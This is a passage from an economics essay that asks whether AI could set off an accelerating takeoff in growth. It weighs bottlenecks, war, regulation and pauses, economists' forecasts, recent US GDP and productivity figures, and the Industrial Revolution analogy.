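An acceleration could also begin and then fade, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If the total cost is 100, making that process ten times cheaper reduces the total to 55, and making it free reduces it only to 50, so efficiency can at most double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples. The comparison was prompted by several observers' impression that agents contribute to research but pick only the low-hanging fruit.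 If that impression is right, early progress is a poor guide to how much more agents can achieve.

### Tasks that resist automation

A similar limit applies to the whole economy. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth, however fast everything else advances. Suppose goods require all tasks in fixed proportions, AI takes over 80% of the work, and everyone who did that work moves to the remaining 20%. Output can then rise at most fivefold.

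That is a one-time gain in the level of output, but an enormous one. If it took twenty years, output would grow by more than 8% a year, which would look like a takeoff to people living through it. Any lasting bottleneck would be enough to rule out growth that accelerates indefinitely, but bottlenecks would have to be much tighter than this to rule out an AI boom.

AI research may be easier to automate than most work, because a computer can often check quickly whether new code runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate for some time without raising GDP much.

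### War, regulation and pauses

War did lasting damage in the past when it destroyed markets or the governments that protected them. AI's supply chain is unusually easy to break because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips. A war there could stop the number of AI workers from growing, and reduce it as existing chips wore out. Not every war would do this. The American economy kept growing strongly in the third quarter of 2026 despite higher oil prices from the war with Iran, according to Business Standard's *US economy expands 3.4% in Q3 as consumer spending, AI investment rise*.

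Political resistance is already delaying some data centre construction. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. If Mokyr is right about competing states, such projects will often move elsewhere, as ribbon weaving moved to Basel. An agreement among the few countries able to build frontier AI would be harder to escape.

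A deliberate pause also differs from the obstruction Mokyr describes, because its supporters generally want time to make AI safer, whereas the weavers wanted to keep the ribbon loom out for good. Unlike the conquest of northern China, a pause would delay a takeoff without destroying knowledge or equipment. It could still last a long time if nobody agreed on when to end it.

### One-off gains from adoption

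The Dutch case raises the possibility that AI will make the economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto describe this possibility in a paper comparing generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. Fortune (2025) reports that they expect AI to make a noteworthy contribution to the level of labour productivity, but see a wide range of outcomes. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before.

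A dynamo is a technology that leads to further inventions, as electric power did, and a microscope is one that makes research more productive. AI might be both, as well as a light bulb. Its use in writing emails or answering customers is like the light bulb, because the gains will run out once every firm has adopted it. Only its use in research could restart growth each time an earlier application matured, as chemistry and electricity did after cotton.

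Business leaders expect AI to bring small productivity gains in the near term. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year.

### What economists expect

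In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist expected American output to grow by 3.5% a year if AI progressed very rapidly. Output would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, 25% more than with growth of 2.5%. In this scenario, AI by 2030 performs at the level of highly competent chief executives, and robots do every task in autonomous factories. Economists gave the scenario an average probability of 14%, which matches the Laplace calculation only by coincidence.

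The wider study also surveyed AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. According to the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the usual forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

Growth of 3.5% a year doubles output in 20 years, far short of a takeoff. Yet the scenario includes most of the conditions Davidson's argument requires, so the economists must expect slow adoption, bottlenecks or regulation to prevent most of the effect. They may be right, but few of them can have studied an economy in which machines do nearly all the work, and the nineteenth century showed that growth can rise above its previous range. People closer to AI research often expect more. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60%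 chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

### Is AI already raising growth?

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government had first reported 3.4% and raised the figure partly because of stronger investment in AI and software. The 0.9-point revision is larger than the difference between the median forecast with AI and the usual forecasts without it. Quarterly growth has also been as low as 0.1% since the start of 2025, so one strong quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

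Much of AI's measurable effect on GDP so far comes from building it. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, note that the investment boom already affects GDP while economists are still debating what AI will do for productivity. A new data centre adds to output while it is under construction, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive. Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to the news site Harici. The contribution would have been larger if less of the equipment had been imported. The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so economists must infer its share from other investment and trade data, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

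Output per hour is a better test of whether AI makes workers more productive. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth has improved, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT and is hard to interpret because it starts just before the pandemic. Martha Gimbel, director of the Budget Lab at Yale, told Quartz that the data are "really, really noisy".

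A small effect from AI at this stage is only weak evidence against a later takeoff. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for technologies such as electricity. The technology gets better and cheaper, then investment and adoption follow, and only then does national productivity measurably rise. Steam followed the same course, contributing almost nothing to British productivity growth for more than a century after Newcomen's engine. But a technology that will only ever have modest effects would also show small gains in its early years.

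### Is the Industrial Revolution the right analogy?

Christiano has described a slow AI takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. The comparison is reasonable because the Industrial Revolution is the only clear case of a large and lasting acceleration in the past thousand years, and it happened when a new source of energy removed a limit that had held back every earlier economy. AI could similarly remove the limit set by the supply of human labour. The analogy also suggests that the start may not be dramatic, since British income per head grew by only 0.2% to 0.4% a year in the late eighteenth century. If AI takeoff were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of that ambiguous half-century would last between six months and five years.

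The same history can support a much slower forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit. Factories needed about forty years to make good use of electric motors, mainly because owners had to redesign the buildings around the motors.

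Others doubt that any past case is similar enough to an AI takeoff. In every earlier episode, including Britain's, people did the inventing, and they couldn't be manufactured. This is a reason to give less weight to both the failed episodes and the slow pace of the successful one. In his post, Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on historical analogies, including his own comparison with European conquest. He likens using past GDP to forecast AI to using past temperatures to forecast fossil fuel use, because AI would cause growth rather than result from it.

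The objection is strongest if AI can do all of research, from choosing questions to running experiments in the physical world. If people still have to do an essential part, their number and working speed will still limit progress, and the history of earlier technologies is a much better guide.
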